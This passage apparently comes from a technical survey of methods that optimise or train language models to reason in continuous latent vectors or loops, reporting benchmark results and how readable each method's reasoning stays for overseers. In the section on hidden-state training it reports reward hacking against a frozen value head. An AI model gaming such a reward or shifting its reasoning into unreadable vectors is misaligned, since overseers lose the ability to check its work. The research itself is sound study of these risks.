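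The model continues from the decoded words, not from the shifted vectors, which is why *GradCuit* (2026) classes LatentSeek as "output-side" optimisation. Given the same garbled opening, the original model would produce the same continuation, as long as it always picks the most likely next word. An overseer who reads the text therefore sees everything that the search passed on to the rest of the solution, though it may be impossible to tell what a token like "theella" contributed.

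### Confidence as a reward

Latent Thought Policy Optimization, which Ye and colleagues propose in the same paper, adds between two and ten placeholder tokens to the question and adjusts their input vectors, which are never turned into text. The search usually takes 20 steps. Each step adds random noise to the vectors, runs the model once and measures how confident the model's next-word predictions are at the placeholders. The model writes nothing until the search ends, when it receives the vectors that gave the highest confidence and writes a solution in ordinary text.

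The confidence score is the average of −log p over the most likely next words, usually the top ten. A higher score means more confidence, because a confident prediction leaves little probability for the other words, which makes their −log p terms large. With only the top two words, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

After each step, the method moves the vectors towards the noise it has just tried, and it moves them further when the confidence was higher. These moves are tiny. With the paper's default settings and a confidence score of 5, the first update changes each coordinate by about 0.005, while the noise changes it by about 5. If the code follows the published formulas, the method mostly tries 20 random perturbations and keeps the one that makes the model most confident. Ye and colleagues found that the best-scoring vectors consistently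 did better than those from the last step, which fits this interpretation.

The tests covered four models on five mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy rose from 42.4% with an ordinary chain of thought to 48.7% with optimised placeholders. Unoptimised placeholders gave 45.9%, so the search added 2.7 points. Solving three more AIME problems accounted for 2.0 of those points, because the average gives each 30-problem AIME set as much weight as GSM8K.

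Ye and colleagues also tuned the method separately for each benchmark. With one fixed configuration, the method averaged 46.8% and did worse than the untouched placeholders on all three larger benchmarks. A more encouraging test used a stronger model, Qwen3 14B, and allowed much longer solutions. Accuracy on the two AIME sets rose from 75% to 80%, or three more problems out of 60.

The method is much faster than LatentSeek, which writes a full solution after every update. On AIME 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 32 seconds per problem, compared with 63 for an ordinary chain of thought and roughly 900 to 1,000 for LatentSeek. It was faster than the ordinary chain of thought because its written solutions were about half as long, at 1,420 tokens instead of 2,886. Ye and colleagues suggest that some of the reasoning happens in the vectors instead. They don't report the length of solutions written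 with unadjusted placeholders, so the difference may come from the prompt. If they are right, eight vectors that overseers can't read would replace about half of the written reasoning.

Confidence is also a poor substitute for correctness. One problem asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The answer is 2220, but the search settled on 120, which contains a 1. The wrong solution had a confidence score of 6.4 and the correct one 4.8. Ye and colleagues prove that a small step towards higher confidence improves expected accuracy only if the gradients of confidence and expected accuracy point in broadly the same direction, which nobody can check for a new problem without knowing the answer.

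LatentSeek's self-grades are also imperfect, but they are at least based on a finished solution, whereas this confidence score comes from the placeholders, before the model has written any of the solution. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) instead favours latent trajectories that a trained classifier predicts will be correct.

### Vectors that models had learned to bypass

*Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applied a confidence reward to models that answer questions about images. Earlier researchers had trained some of these models to produce, before answering, a few latent vectors that represent the relevant parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues found that the vectors matched the relevant image regions better as training went on, while the model's accuracy only fluctuated. When they gave the original model the vectors from later in training,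 its accuracy rose steadily. They conclude that training improved the vectors but also taught the model to rely little on them and answer directly from the image.

Their own method leaves the weights fixed and optimises four vectors for each question. In the first five steps, it pulls the vectors towards the image patches that receive the most attention from the question and pushes them away from less relevant patches. It then adds noise for 15 steps and rewards predictions that become more certain from one vector to the next. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy rose by 1.9 to 8.7 points across all eight benchmarks. Three other models also improved on nearly every benchmark.

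The reward accounts for only part of the gain. On MMVP, a visual reasoning benchmark, the first stage raised accuracy from 68.7% to 72.0%, and the reward added one more point. On Hull-Bench, a similar benchmark, the two stages contributed about equally. Accuracy on Hull-Bench peaked at 15 reward steps and then fell, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of over-optimisation. They used Hull-Bench to choose the number of steps, but it is also one of the eight test benchmarks, so the result on it is probably slightly inflated.

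To check that the model used the optimised vectors, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with vectors from a different question. Accuracy on MMVP fell by 7 points, while the same swap lowered the conventionally trained models' accuracy by at most about 0.3 points. Removing the optimised vectors altogether lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, back to the model's original level. The answers therefore depend on the vectors, and the wrong vectors were worse than none. These tests don't show what the vectors represent, however, and unlike LatentSeek's vectors, they never become words that an overseer could inspect.

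### Comparisons at equal cost

Any method that uses extra computation on a problem should be compared with writing several solutions and choosing among them. *∇-Reasoner* (2026), which uses gradient descent in latent space, solved 71.0% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and 23.3% of those in AIME 2024 with the Qwen2.5 7B base model. These were the highest scores among the test-time methods compared, which included best-of-N and majority voting. The AIME score is again based on few problems, with seven solved out of 30.

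*Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LatentSeek on two models with six benchmarks of image questions, three for perception and three for reasoning. It used two different rewards, which gave eight averages, one for each combination of model, reward and benchmark group. In six of the eight, LatentSeek did worse than a single ordinary chain of thought. This suggests that LatentSeek's original gains may not carry over to other tasks and graders. However, the study is not a direct replication, because it replaced the self-grades with rule-based rewards and LatentSeek generated roughly a third fewer solutions than the sampling methods, which were each given 16 extra solutions.

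Ma and colleagues also propose a modified version of LatentSeek. It sends one reward to the vectors behind words that depend on the image and another to the vectors behind words the model was unsure about. It beat best of 16 by 0.5 to 1.6 points in all four group averages. It took about as much computing time as best of 16, although it needed nearly twice as many scoring passes.

Ma and colleagues also sampled ordinary solutions and used their reasoning reward only to choose among them. In three of the four group averages, this alone produced more than three quarters of the new method's gain over a single chain of thought. Some of the remaining gain may come from how the new method picks its final answer, a majority vote with the reward as a tie-breaker. The adjusted vectors themselves therefore contribute little in most of these tests. The exception is reasoning with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where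 the full method gained 2.6 points and choosing among samples gained 0.6.

The new method also penalises vectors for moving far from their starting values, much as a KL penalty does in training. In one example, the model counted one dog in a picture before the updates. After them, it wrote "Another dog is partially visible behind the couch" and gave the correct count of two. Ma and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method and did not measure readability. Still, it shows that adjusted vectors can lead to reasoning that an overseer can read and check against the picture.

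## Experiments that train models to reason in continuous thoughts

Other researchers use the reward to change the model's weights instead of the vectors for a single problem. They make as many as three claims about the resulting latent model: it answers better than it did before reinforcement learning, it needs fewer steps than a model that reasons in writing, and it is more accurate than a model that received the same reward for written reasoning. The third claim is the hardest to establish, because rewards improve written reasoning too.

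The methods differ mainly in what the model feeds back to itself between steps. Some use mixtures of word embeddings, and others, such as Coconut, use plain last-layer hidden states.

### Mixtures that stay close to words

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, let the model sample a word at every step as usual, but add a soft token to the word's embedding before the next step. They call the method Hybrid Reasoning Policy Optimization, or HRPO. A gate controls the proportions:

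next input = a × word + √(1 − a²) × i × mixture

The numbers a and i lie between 0 and 1, and the model computes them for each coordinate from the word it has just sampled. At the start of training, a is close to 1, so the model works from almost ordinary text. The mixture is multiplied by at most 0.14 when a = 0.99 and by at most 0.31 when a = 0.95. The sampled words supply the probabilities that a policy gradient needs. The mixtures change whenever the weights do, so Yue and colleagues use each attempt for only one update.

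The two simpler designs that Yue and colleagues tried did worse. Feeding back raw hidden states, with no prior training to prepare the model for them, produced nonsense and a reward of zero. Feeding back only the mixture worked for a few hundred steps, then the reward collapsed and recovered slowly. With the gate, training was about as stable as GRPO on written reasoning, and the mixture's share grew steadily. That growth is weak evidence that the reward favoured the mixture, because they also chose a strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, partly to push the gate towards the mixture.

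An overseer can still read the sampled words, but they no longer contain everything that passes to the next step. Most of the published examples are readable, though some mix Chinese into the English. In one, the model was asked to simplify (7⁻¹)⁻¹, wrote that "the Rhythm Method is the only way to teach music", and then gave the correct answer. Yue and colleagues count this among the patterns that lead to correct answers but don't report how common it is.

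Butt and colleagues, who add Gaussian noise to soft tokens, separated the effect of the noise from that of the mixing by also training models with "fuzzy" tokens, which are the embeddings of single words plus the same noise. Fuzzy training did about as well as soft training, and sometimes better, so the benefits they report probably don't depend on holding several words in one vector. When they tested each trained model with ordinary words, fuzzy tokens and soft tokens, ordinary words generally worked best, whichever kind the model had trained on. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures mainly to make the model explore during training and has it write normally afterwards. A developer who used either method this way would deploy a model whose reasoning is ordinary text.

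SofT-GRPO keeps the mixtures at test time, but each one is nearly a single word. Zheng and colleagues divide the noisy scores by 0.1 before turning them into weights, which exaggerates the differences between them. Even when two words are equally likely, one gets more than 90% of the weight about nine times out of ten. Training collapsed when they divided by 0.25 instead, which allows more blending. It also collapsed when they removed a filter that keeps unlikely words out of the mixture. They think the blended inputs had drifted outside the range of inputs the model was originally trained on.

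They also found steps where the trained model gave high probability to both "Yeah" and "No", and they suggest that it was keeping several branches of reasoning open. But with weights this lopsided, most such steps would pass on mainly one of the two words.

### Why shorter chains are harder to train

Unlike HRPO and SofT-GRPO, which start from models that reason at ordinary length, *Latent-GRPO* starts from a model that has already learned from worked solutions to compress its reasoning. On easy word problems, this starting model uses about 20 mixtures, while a model trained on the written solutions uses 63 tokens. Standard GRPO always made the starting model collapse. *Latent-GRPO* identifies three causes and gives a fix for each.

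One cause is that random exploration can push the model into vectors it never learned to interpret, after which it often generates steps without end. The remedy is to leave any attempt that reaches the length limit out of the scoring. If two of eight attempts are correct, four are wrong and two never finish, ordinary GRPO gives each correct attempt a score of +1.7 and each of the other six −0.6. With the unfinished attempts left out, each correct attempt scores +1.4, each wrong one −0.7 and each unfinished one zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the unfinished attempts, and they no longer distort the other scores.

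The other two causes, described in the theory section, are negative noise and the averaging of different correct solutions. The remedies are to shift the noise above zero and to update the first step from only one correct attempt.

When the researchers removed the shift, accuracy fell sharply and training eventually collapsed on both easy and hard problems. Removing the first-step rule reduced the gain on easy problems and caused severe instability on hard ones. These results suggest that the chance variation in the original noise formula is harmful in practice. The researchers did not test the effect of removing the length rule.

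### Training models that feed back hidden states

A plain hidden state has no probability, so developers who use one must either leave the latent steps out of the reward calculation or find another signal for those steps. Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) tried both in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with the Coconut procedure until it replaced its written reasoning with six continuous thoughts, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 math problems.

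Özeren and Assenmacher first applied GRPO only to the text after the continuous thoughts, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. The same base model, trained to reason in writing and then given GRPO on the same problems, rose from 22.0% to 38.7%. They point out that GRPO usually helps by reinforcing useful intermediate words and lengthening the reasoning, but the latent model had no intermediate words and its reasoning had a fixed length. Giving it more continuous thoughts at test time didn't help, and accuracy dropped sharply at 64. The low starting accuracy probably mattered too, because a model that solves one problem in twelve will often fail every attempt in a group, and such groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

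Their second method, Latent RL, scores the continuous thoughts directly. A small added layer, the value head, learns to predict from each thought whether the final answer will be correct. Training then changes the model's weights to raise that prediction. Training fluctuated when the value head kept learning alongside the model. With the value head frozen, the predicted reward rose steadily but accuracy did not. The researchers attribute this partly to reward hacking, in which the model learned to produce thoughts that scored well without reasoning any better. Training on a classifier's reading of internal states carries a similar risk, because optimising those states can make the classifier's readings inaccurate.

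Jung uses dropout to make the latent steps vary between attempts, as do You and colleagues. Jung raised a Coconut model's accuracy on GSM8K from 27.29% to 29.01%, which is about 23 more problems solved out of 1,319. Both scores are below the 34.1% that Hao and colleagues originally reported for Coconut with GPT-2.

Surrogate Latent Policy Optimization (SLPO), developed by You et al., gives each continuous thought an approximate probability and also lets the model decide when to stop thinking. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers generate latent trajectories, cut each one off at every permitted length and have the model answer from that point. A stopping head learns to favour the lengths that led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the thoughts, the answer and the stopping decision together, with a limit of 12 thoughts.

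They applied SLPO to Coconut models and to models trained with CODI, another method that teaches continuous thoughts by imitating a model that reasons in writing. Both kinds included a GPT-2 version with 124 million parameters and a Llama 3.2 version with a billion. The comparison models used a fixed number of thoughts, so part of any improvement may come from the stopping head.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, the largest model in this group, with a method they call Switch-GRPO. By the end of training, the model entered latent mode about once per problem, for at least four steps, and wrote about 1,700 tokens of text. The reward acts directly only on the text, so a good deal of the improvement may come from better reasoning in the text.

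### Results side by side

The table gives accuracy in per cent for one attempt per problem, averaged across benchmarks where a study used several. The last column gives the length of the latent model's reasoning, followed by the length of written reasoning trained with rewards. For Yang and colleagues, this column counts only visible tokens. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study and model | Test | Latent model before rewards | Latent model after rewards | Written reasoning with rewards | Length: latent / written |
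|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Five mathematics and science sets | – | 61.7 | 60.7 | – |
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | Same five sets | – | 70.0 | 69.1 | – |
| Butt and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B (soft training, ordinary words at test time) | MATH-500 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 49.1 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Five mathematics sets | 56.3 | 61.4 | 61.3 | – |
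| Zheng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Same five sets | 25.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Same five sets | 73.4 | 73.7 | 73.7 | – |
| *Latent-GRPO*, Llama 3.2 1B | Four easy mathematics sets | 50.5 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 21 / 94 |
| *Latent-GRPO*, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Three hard mathematics sets and one science set | 27.0 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 1,649 / 5,466 |
| Özeren and Assenmacher, Qwen2.5 1.5B (GRPO) | MATH-500 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 38.7 | 18 / 366 |
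| Jung, Coconut model | GSM8K | 27.3 | 29.0 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | MATH-500 | 66.7 | 79.3 | – | 1,721 / – |
| You and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut | Three easy mathematics sets | 22.3 | 25.0 | – | – |
| You and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B with CODI | Same three sets | 54.6 | 55.0 | – | 5.8 / – |

Scores from different rows are not directly comparable, because the studies differ in training data, prompts and length limits as well as in method.

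### Improvement over the same latent model

Most of the evidence suggests that training with rewards improves latent models, but the size of the improvement varies widely. *Latent-GRPO* reports gains of 7.9 points on easy problems and 14.8 on hard ones. Models that feed back only plain hidden states improved much less, with average gains of 0.1 to 2.7 points across the four combinations that You and colleagues tested.

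Their results are more consistent when the model gets several attempts. Pass@8 (the share of problems a model solves at least once in eight attempts) and pass@16 both rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain, 12.1 points, came on a set of easy arithmetic problems with the Llama version of Coconut. That model started at 45%, about half the score of the much smaller GPT-2 version, so reinforcement learning may have been repairing a poorly trained model.

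The 12.6-point gain for Switch-GRPO is harder to interpret because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 79.3% both as the accuracy on all of MATH-500 and as the accuracy on only the problems where the model entered latent mode. An appendix gives 72.6% for the default setting. If the figures cover only problems where the model entered latent mode, some of the gain may come from a change in which problems were counted. The model used latent mode on 81% of problems before reinforcement learning and 58% afterwards, and the problems in the smaller set may have been easier.

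Models may not have to train on continuous thoughts to get these gains. Zheng and colleagues took models trained with ordinary GRPO on written reasoning and let them use soft tokens at test time. Their average scores were 60.3%, 32.6% and 73.8%, compared with 61.4%, 32.8% and 73.7% for SofT-GRPO. For the two larger models, training on soft tokens added almost nothing to what training on text achieved, even when the models reasoned in soft tokens at test time.

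### Where the savings come from

*Latent-GRPO* provides the strongest evidence that latent reasoning can reach comparable accuracy with less computation. Its chains are 4.4 times shorter on easy problems and 3.3 times shorter on hard ones than those of the reward-trained model that reasons in writing. A latent step takes roughly as much computation as a written token, so shorter chains reduce the total.

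The model had already learned to use short chains of continuous thoughts from compressed solutions before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy and made the chains slightly longer, from 19.8 to 21.2 steps on easy problems and from 1,309 to 1,649 on hard ones. Written reasoning also grew longer under reinforcement learning, from 63 to 94 tokens on easy problems and from 4,798 to 5,466 on hard ones, so the absolute difference in length between the two methods increased.

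The savings are smaller when the model keeps writing. After Switch-GRPO, the model wrote 17% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than a model trained to imitate written solutions, and its accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On GSM8K, it wrote 12% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 0.6 points higher. HRPO's responses became shorter than GRPO's during training, most clearly when the gate let in more of the mixture from the start. SofT-GRPO's chains were about as long as those of written GRPO.

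Özeren and Assenmacher's latent model produced 18 tokens per MATH-500 problem instead of 366 but solved only a quarter as many problems. You et al. had better results on GSM8K, which is easier. Their CODI model with SLPO scored 1.2 points higher than a model trained to write out worked solutions and used 75% fewer reasoning steps, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning.

*Latent-GRPO* compares compressed latent models with a written model that had no incentive to be brief. A fair test of token use would reward the written model for brevity too. When Yang and colleagues gave their own model a bonus for short correct answers that used latent mode, its visible text shrank by a third, from 1,919 to 1,276 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.0%. A brevity bonus might not close the gap in *Latent-GRPO*, however, because the latent models there save far more than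 a third.

For an overseer, how a method shortens the reasoning matters as much as how much it shortens it. HRPO still produces a word at every step. In *Latent-GRPO*, the shorter chain consists of mixtures, and the model writes ordinary text only for the answer.

### Against written reasoning with the same reward

For comparison, five of the studies also used rewards to train a model that reasons in writing. In most of them, the two approaches were about equally accurate on a single attempt. SofT-GRPO beat GRPO on written reasoning by an average of 0.13 points across three models. On the largest of the three, neither method improved much on the original model, so that comparison provides little evidence about which is the better training method.

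In the headline results, HRPO leads by about one point on mathematics and science, but those results combine the best gate setting for each benchmark. With one setting for all five benchmarks, its lead over GRPO is 0.1 to 0.7 points for the 1.5B model and zero to 0.5 points for the 3B model. Its lead is larger on factual questions that come with retrieved Wikipedia passages. On these, the 1.5B model gave an exactly correct answer 33.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% with GRPO and 30.7% with PPO, an older policy gradient method that trains a second model to estimate rewards. With a single gate setting, HRPO scored between 32.4% and 32.9%, still ahead of both.

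On a single attempt, fuzzy training was broadly comparable to ordinary training, but soft training did worse when the training problems were hard. Butt and colleagues describe all three as broadly comparable. After training on MATH or on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition-style problems, soft training trailed ordinary training on MATH-500 by 4 to 5 points. After training on the easier GSM8K, the Llama 3B model scored 43.5% on MATH-500 with soft training and 34.6% with ordinary training.

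Özeren and Assenmacher found by far the largest difference, with written reasoning scoring 29.5 points higher than latent reasoning. Their result is compatible with that of *Latent-GRPO* because the setups differed. Özeren and Assenmacher limited the model to six plain hidden states, and before reinforcement learning their latent model solved fewer than half as many problems as the written one. *Latent-GRPO* used mixtures of words, allowed more than a thousand steps on hard problems and started with a latent model only three points behind the written one.

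In mathematics, latent reasoning clearly beat written reasoning only on the hard problems in *Latent-GRPO*, by an average of 4.3 points. The written baseline leaves room for doubt about that lead. More than half of it comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is about three problems out of 30. The lead on MATH-500, 80.4% against 75.2%, is better evidence because it covers more problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, written reasoning was ahead by 1.6 points.

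Both 7B models in that study were also weak for their size. The latent one scored 80.4% on MATH-500 and 26.6% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. A 1.5B model in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, which had learned long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scored 84.6% and 30.6% before any further reinforcement learning. *Latent-GRPO* deliberately matched the training data of its two models, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves open whether latent reasoning could perform as well as a well-trained written reasoner. On easy problems, where the latent model led by 0.3 points, the written model's training collapsed partway through, so a better-tuned baseline might have scored higher.

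### More attempts, more variety

The advantage of continuous training is clearer when a model can try each problem many times. With 32 attempts per problem, SofT-GRPO raised the share of problems solved by 2.2 percentage points over written GRPO, averaged over the three models. Butt and colleagues found a similar pattern with a Llama 3B model trained on MATH, which solved 82.2% of MATH-500 within 32 attempts after soft training and 78.7% after ordinary training.

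However, the untrained model solved 82.0%, so soft training mainly avoided a loss. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning often makes a model repeat a narrower set of solutions, which makes it more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts. Butt and colleagues saw an extreme case with Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary training on GSM8K cut the model's MATH-500 score from 44.4% to 20.2%, while soft training left it at 44.7%. Soft training also left the GSM8K score unchanged at 82.6%, so in this case it may have preserved the model's abilities largely because it changed the model so little.

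SofT-GRPO improved on the untrained model by 0.8 to 2.1 points within 32 attempts. *Latent-GRPO* reports a much larger gain over written reasoning. With noise added at test time, its 7B model solved up to 50.0% of AIME 2024 and 53.3% of AIME 2025 within 64 attempts, compared with 23.3% and 30.0% for written GRPO. The noise lowered its accuracy on a single attempt.

These gains are useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. An answer key can do this during further training, but a user with a new problem doesn't have one. Zheng and colleagues tried majority voting, which needs no answer key. Over 32 attempts, the 1.5B model scored 75.5% when trained with SofT-GRPO and 70.9% when trained with written GRPO. The original model, reasoning in writing with no further training, scored 75.4%.

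### Small models and mathematics tests

The models in these experiments have 124 million to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than current leading systems. The results don't show a consistent trend with model size. HRPO's lead over the best written method on factual questions shrank from 3.0 points at 1.5B parameters to 1.3 points at 3B. In *Latent-GRPO*, the larger model had the larger lead, but it was also given harder problems and started from different training data, so size may not be the reason.

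Very small models are an especially poor guide to how latent reasoning compares with written reasoning. A larger model has usually learned more from written reasoning before latent training begins, so its latent version has more to match. With Qwen3 8B, Yang and colleagues' own version of Coconut scored 46.6% on MATH-500 and CODI scored 48.3%, while training the model to imitate written solutions gave 80.6%. Coconut and CODI both used only about ten visible tokens, and Switch-GRPO closed most of the gap by letting the model write again.

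Nearly all the training rewards came from mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, though Yue and colleagues also rewarded factual and multiple-choice answers. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the learning carried over to science questions and short programming tasks, using the 1.5B model. SofT-GRPO averaged 59.1% and written GRPO 58.6%, which gave no sign that soft training had harmed other abilities. None of these tests resembles what current AI agents do, which may involve running for hours, using tools and receiving a reward only at the end. Such tasks produce much longer chains of reasoning, so errors could accumulate in unreadable steps and an overseer would have more reason to want to read them.

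## Experiments on looped models

A looped model draws every word from known probabilities, so there is no need to assign a probability to a continuous thought. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which parts of a long computation contributed to a reward, because the model may pass through nearly 200 layers before it writes a word, and ordinary GRPO scores only the word.

### How Huginn and Ouro run their layers

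Most of this work uses two small open models. One is Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn's eight layers. Two opening layers process the text, four middle layers form the loop, and two closing layers turn the result into a word prediction. The loop starts from random noise. Each pass combines the output of the previous pass with the output of the opening layers, so the question stays available throughout. With the default 32 loops, each word takes 132 layers of computation.

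Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro in two sizes: 24 layers with 1.4 billion parameters and 48 layers with 2.6 billion. Both models run their whole stack four times, so each word passes through 96 layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. They were trained to predict the next word after every loop, and they have an exit gate that gives the probability of stopping after each loop if the model has not already stopped. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the model stops at loop 1 with probability 0.10, at loop 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, at loop 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and at loop 4 with the remaining probability of 0.36.

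Ouro-Thinking, the version trained on worked reasoning, also writes a chain of thought, and its accuracy depends heavily on the number of loops. The 2.6B model solved 3% of AIME 2024 with one loop, 52% with two, 70% with three and 65% with four. Running it for eight loops, twice as many as in training, lowered the score to 39%.

The latent trajectory in these models is the sequence of hidden states at the end of each loop. For a single word, Ouro's trajectory has four vectors and Huginn's has 32. Because Huginn starts from random noise, the same question can produce different trajectories and answers.

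### Why early attempts to improve Ouro failed

After training Ouro-Thinking on 8.3 million worked examples, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve it with GRPO and a related method. The software they used to generate attempts quickly requires every word to pass through the same number of layers, but the exit gate can stop at different loops for different words. They first tried generating every word with all four loops and computing the training signal at the loop where the gate would have stopped. The words and the signal therefore came from different depths, and accuracy did not improve. Fixing the depth at four loops removed the mismatch and training ran normally, but the model still did no better than before. They suspect that such small models had little left to gain after so much supervised training.

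Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame credit assignment instead. GRPO changes the probability of each word in the final loop's prediction, and the training signal has to pass back through that prediction to reach the earlier loops. It does reach them, through the chain rule and the weights that all the loops share, but they argue that it is too indirect to be of much use.

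Other results with GRPO are mixed. In Williams and Tureci's own experiments, GRPO raised the 2.6B model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.8% to 42.5%. In *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GRPO cut the 1.4B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.2% to 4.2%, and the 2.6B model's from 81.8% to 6.6%. Tang, Jiang and colleagues started from the base models, while Williams and Tureci started from Ouro-Thinking. Ordinary GRPO can evidently help a looped model a little, and the starting model and training settings may matter as much as the loops.

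### Rewarding the prediction of every loop

Williams and Tureci call their method Reward Latent Thought Trajectories, or RLTT. For each word in an attempt, GRPO raises

A × log p₄(word)

where A is the attempt's score relative to its group and p₄ is the probability that the fourth loop gave to the word. RLTT replaces this with a weighted sum over the loops:

A × [ω₁ log p₁(word) + ω₂ log p₂(word) + ω₃ log p₃(word) + ω₄ log p₄(word)]

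The weights add up to 1. In the main experiments they are the exit probabilities, which would be 0.10, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.36 in the example above.

Suppose a correct attempt has a score of 1.7 and contains the word "40", which the first loop gave a probability of 0.2 and the fourth gave 0.9. The push on the word's logit at each loop is the attempt's score times the loop's weight times one minus the probability. GRPO gives the fourth loop a weight of 1, so it pushes that loop by 1.7 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.17. RLTT pushes the fourth loop by only 0.06, but it also pushes the first loop, which has a weight of 0.10, by 1.7 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.14. Early loops can therefore get a strong signal despite their low weights, because their predictions are often further from the final word.

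The reward is still 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so RLTT doesn't measure whether the first loop computed something useful. It makes every loop more likely to predict the words of successful attempts and less likely to predict those of failed ones. Since the model drew those words from the fourth loop's prediction, the standard policy gradient argument applies only to that loop's term. The terms for the earlier loops are closer to teaching them to imitate the fourth loop when it succeeds.

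Williams and Tureci trained both sizes of Ouro-Thinking on problems from MATH, with four loops throughout. Each of the 140 training steps used 32 problems, with eight attempts per problem and at most 2,048 tokens per attempt. The GRPO runs used the same data and settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, as reported in the version of the paper published at the ICML 2026 conference. The first five benchmarks cover mathematics. ARC-C, MMLU-ST and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks.

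| Benchmark | 1.4B: original | 1.4B: GRPO | 1.4B: RLTT | 2.6B: original | 2.6B: GRPO | 2.6B: RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.2 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.7 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
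| ARC-C | 90.7 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| MMLU-ST | 78.4 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 86.1 | 89.6 |
| GPQA | 12.1 | 14.7 | 26.8 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 38.4 |
| MBPP | 53.6 | 51.6 | 56.7 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 64.6 |

The abstract reports gains over GRPO of 5.8% for the smaller model and 10.9% for the larger. These are percentage points averaged over the first four benchmarks, and including GSM8K reduces them to 4.3 and 8.7. The AIME sets are small, but RLTT's advantage on the larger model held up when Williams and Tureci repeated the tests with ten random seeds. On AIME 2024, that model averaged 32.3% with RLTT and 17.7% with GRPO. The seeds affected only how the trained model sampled its answers.

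The choice of weights made little difference in mathematics. The larger model scored 85.0% on MATH-500 with equal weights for all four loops and 86.8% with weights that rise steadily from loop to loop.

### Shorter solutions under a tight limit

Much of RLTT's advantage comes from finishing in fewer tokens. Its written solutions became much shorter during training than GRPO's, and the tests allowed at most 3,072 tokens per mathematics problem. On MATH-500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the larger model scored 78.4% with RLTT and 42.4% with GRPO. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the scores were 89.8% and 80.8%, so RLTT still led by nine points.

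Even 4,096 tokens is short for a model that writes long chains of thought. Zhu and colleagues measured 64.7% on AIME 2024 for the original 2.6B model, almost twice its score after RLTT, but their settings probably allowed much longer solutions. Qwen3 4B, a non-looped model, scored 61.3% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 3.3% in Williams and Tureci's. RLTT clearly helps Ouro reason briefly, but it is still unknown whether it makes Ouro more capable when length is not constrained.

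RLTT trained only on mathematics, but it also beat GRPO on all four of the other benchmarks, by an average of 5.3 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger. The same caution applies to these gains. The biggest was on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. The original model and the GRPO model both scored below that, so they must often have run out of tokens before giving a valid answer. The smaller gains on MMLU-ST and MBPP are better evidence of transfer, though shorter solutions may have helped there too.

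Williams and Tureci stress that nothing in the reward favours short solutions. The 2,048-token limit favours them indirectly, because an attempt cut off at the limit gets no reward, but GRPO had the same limit and shortened its solutions less. They also offer a proof that RLTT favours shorter solutions, which assumes that training trades correctness against a penalty for the model's uncertainty about each word, and that this penalty is at least as large under RLTT as under GRPO. The actual objective has no such explicit penalty, so the proof illustrates how RLTT could shorten solutions more than it explains why it did.

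An overseer needs to know what the shorter text leaves out. In one published example, the models had to count the ways to colour eight regions in a ring with four colours so that no neighbours match. Both trained models reached 3⁸ + 3 = 6564 by the same formula. The RLTT model checked the answer briefly and stopped, while the GRPO model then rederived it several times. At least in this hand-picked case, the shorter text still contains the decisive step.

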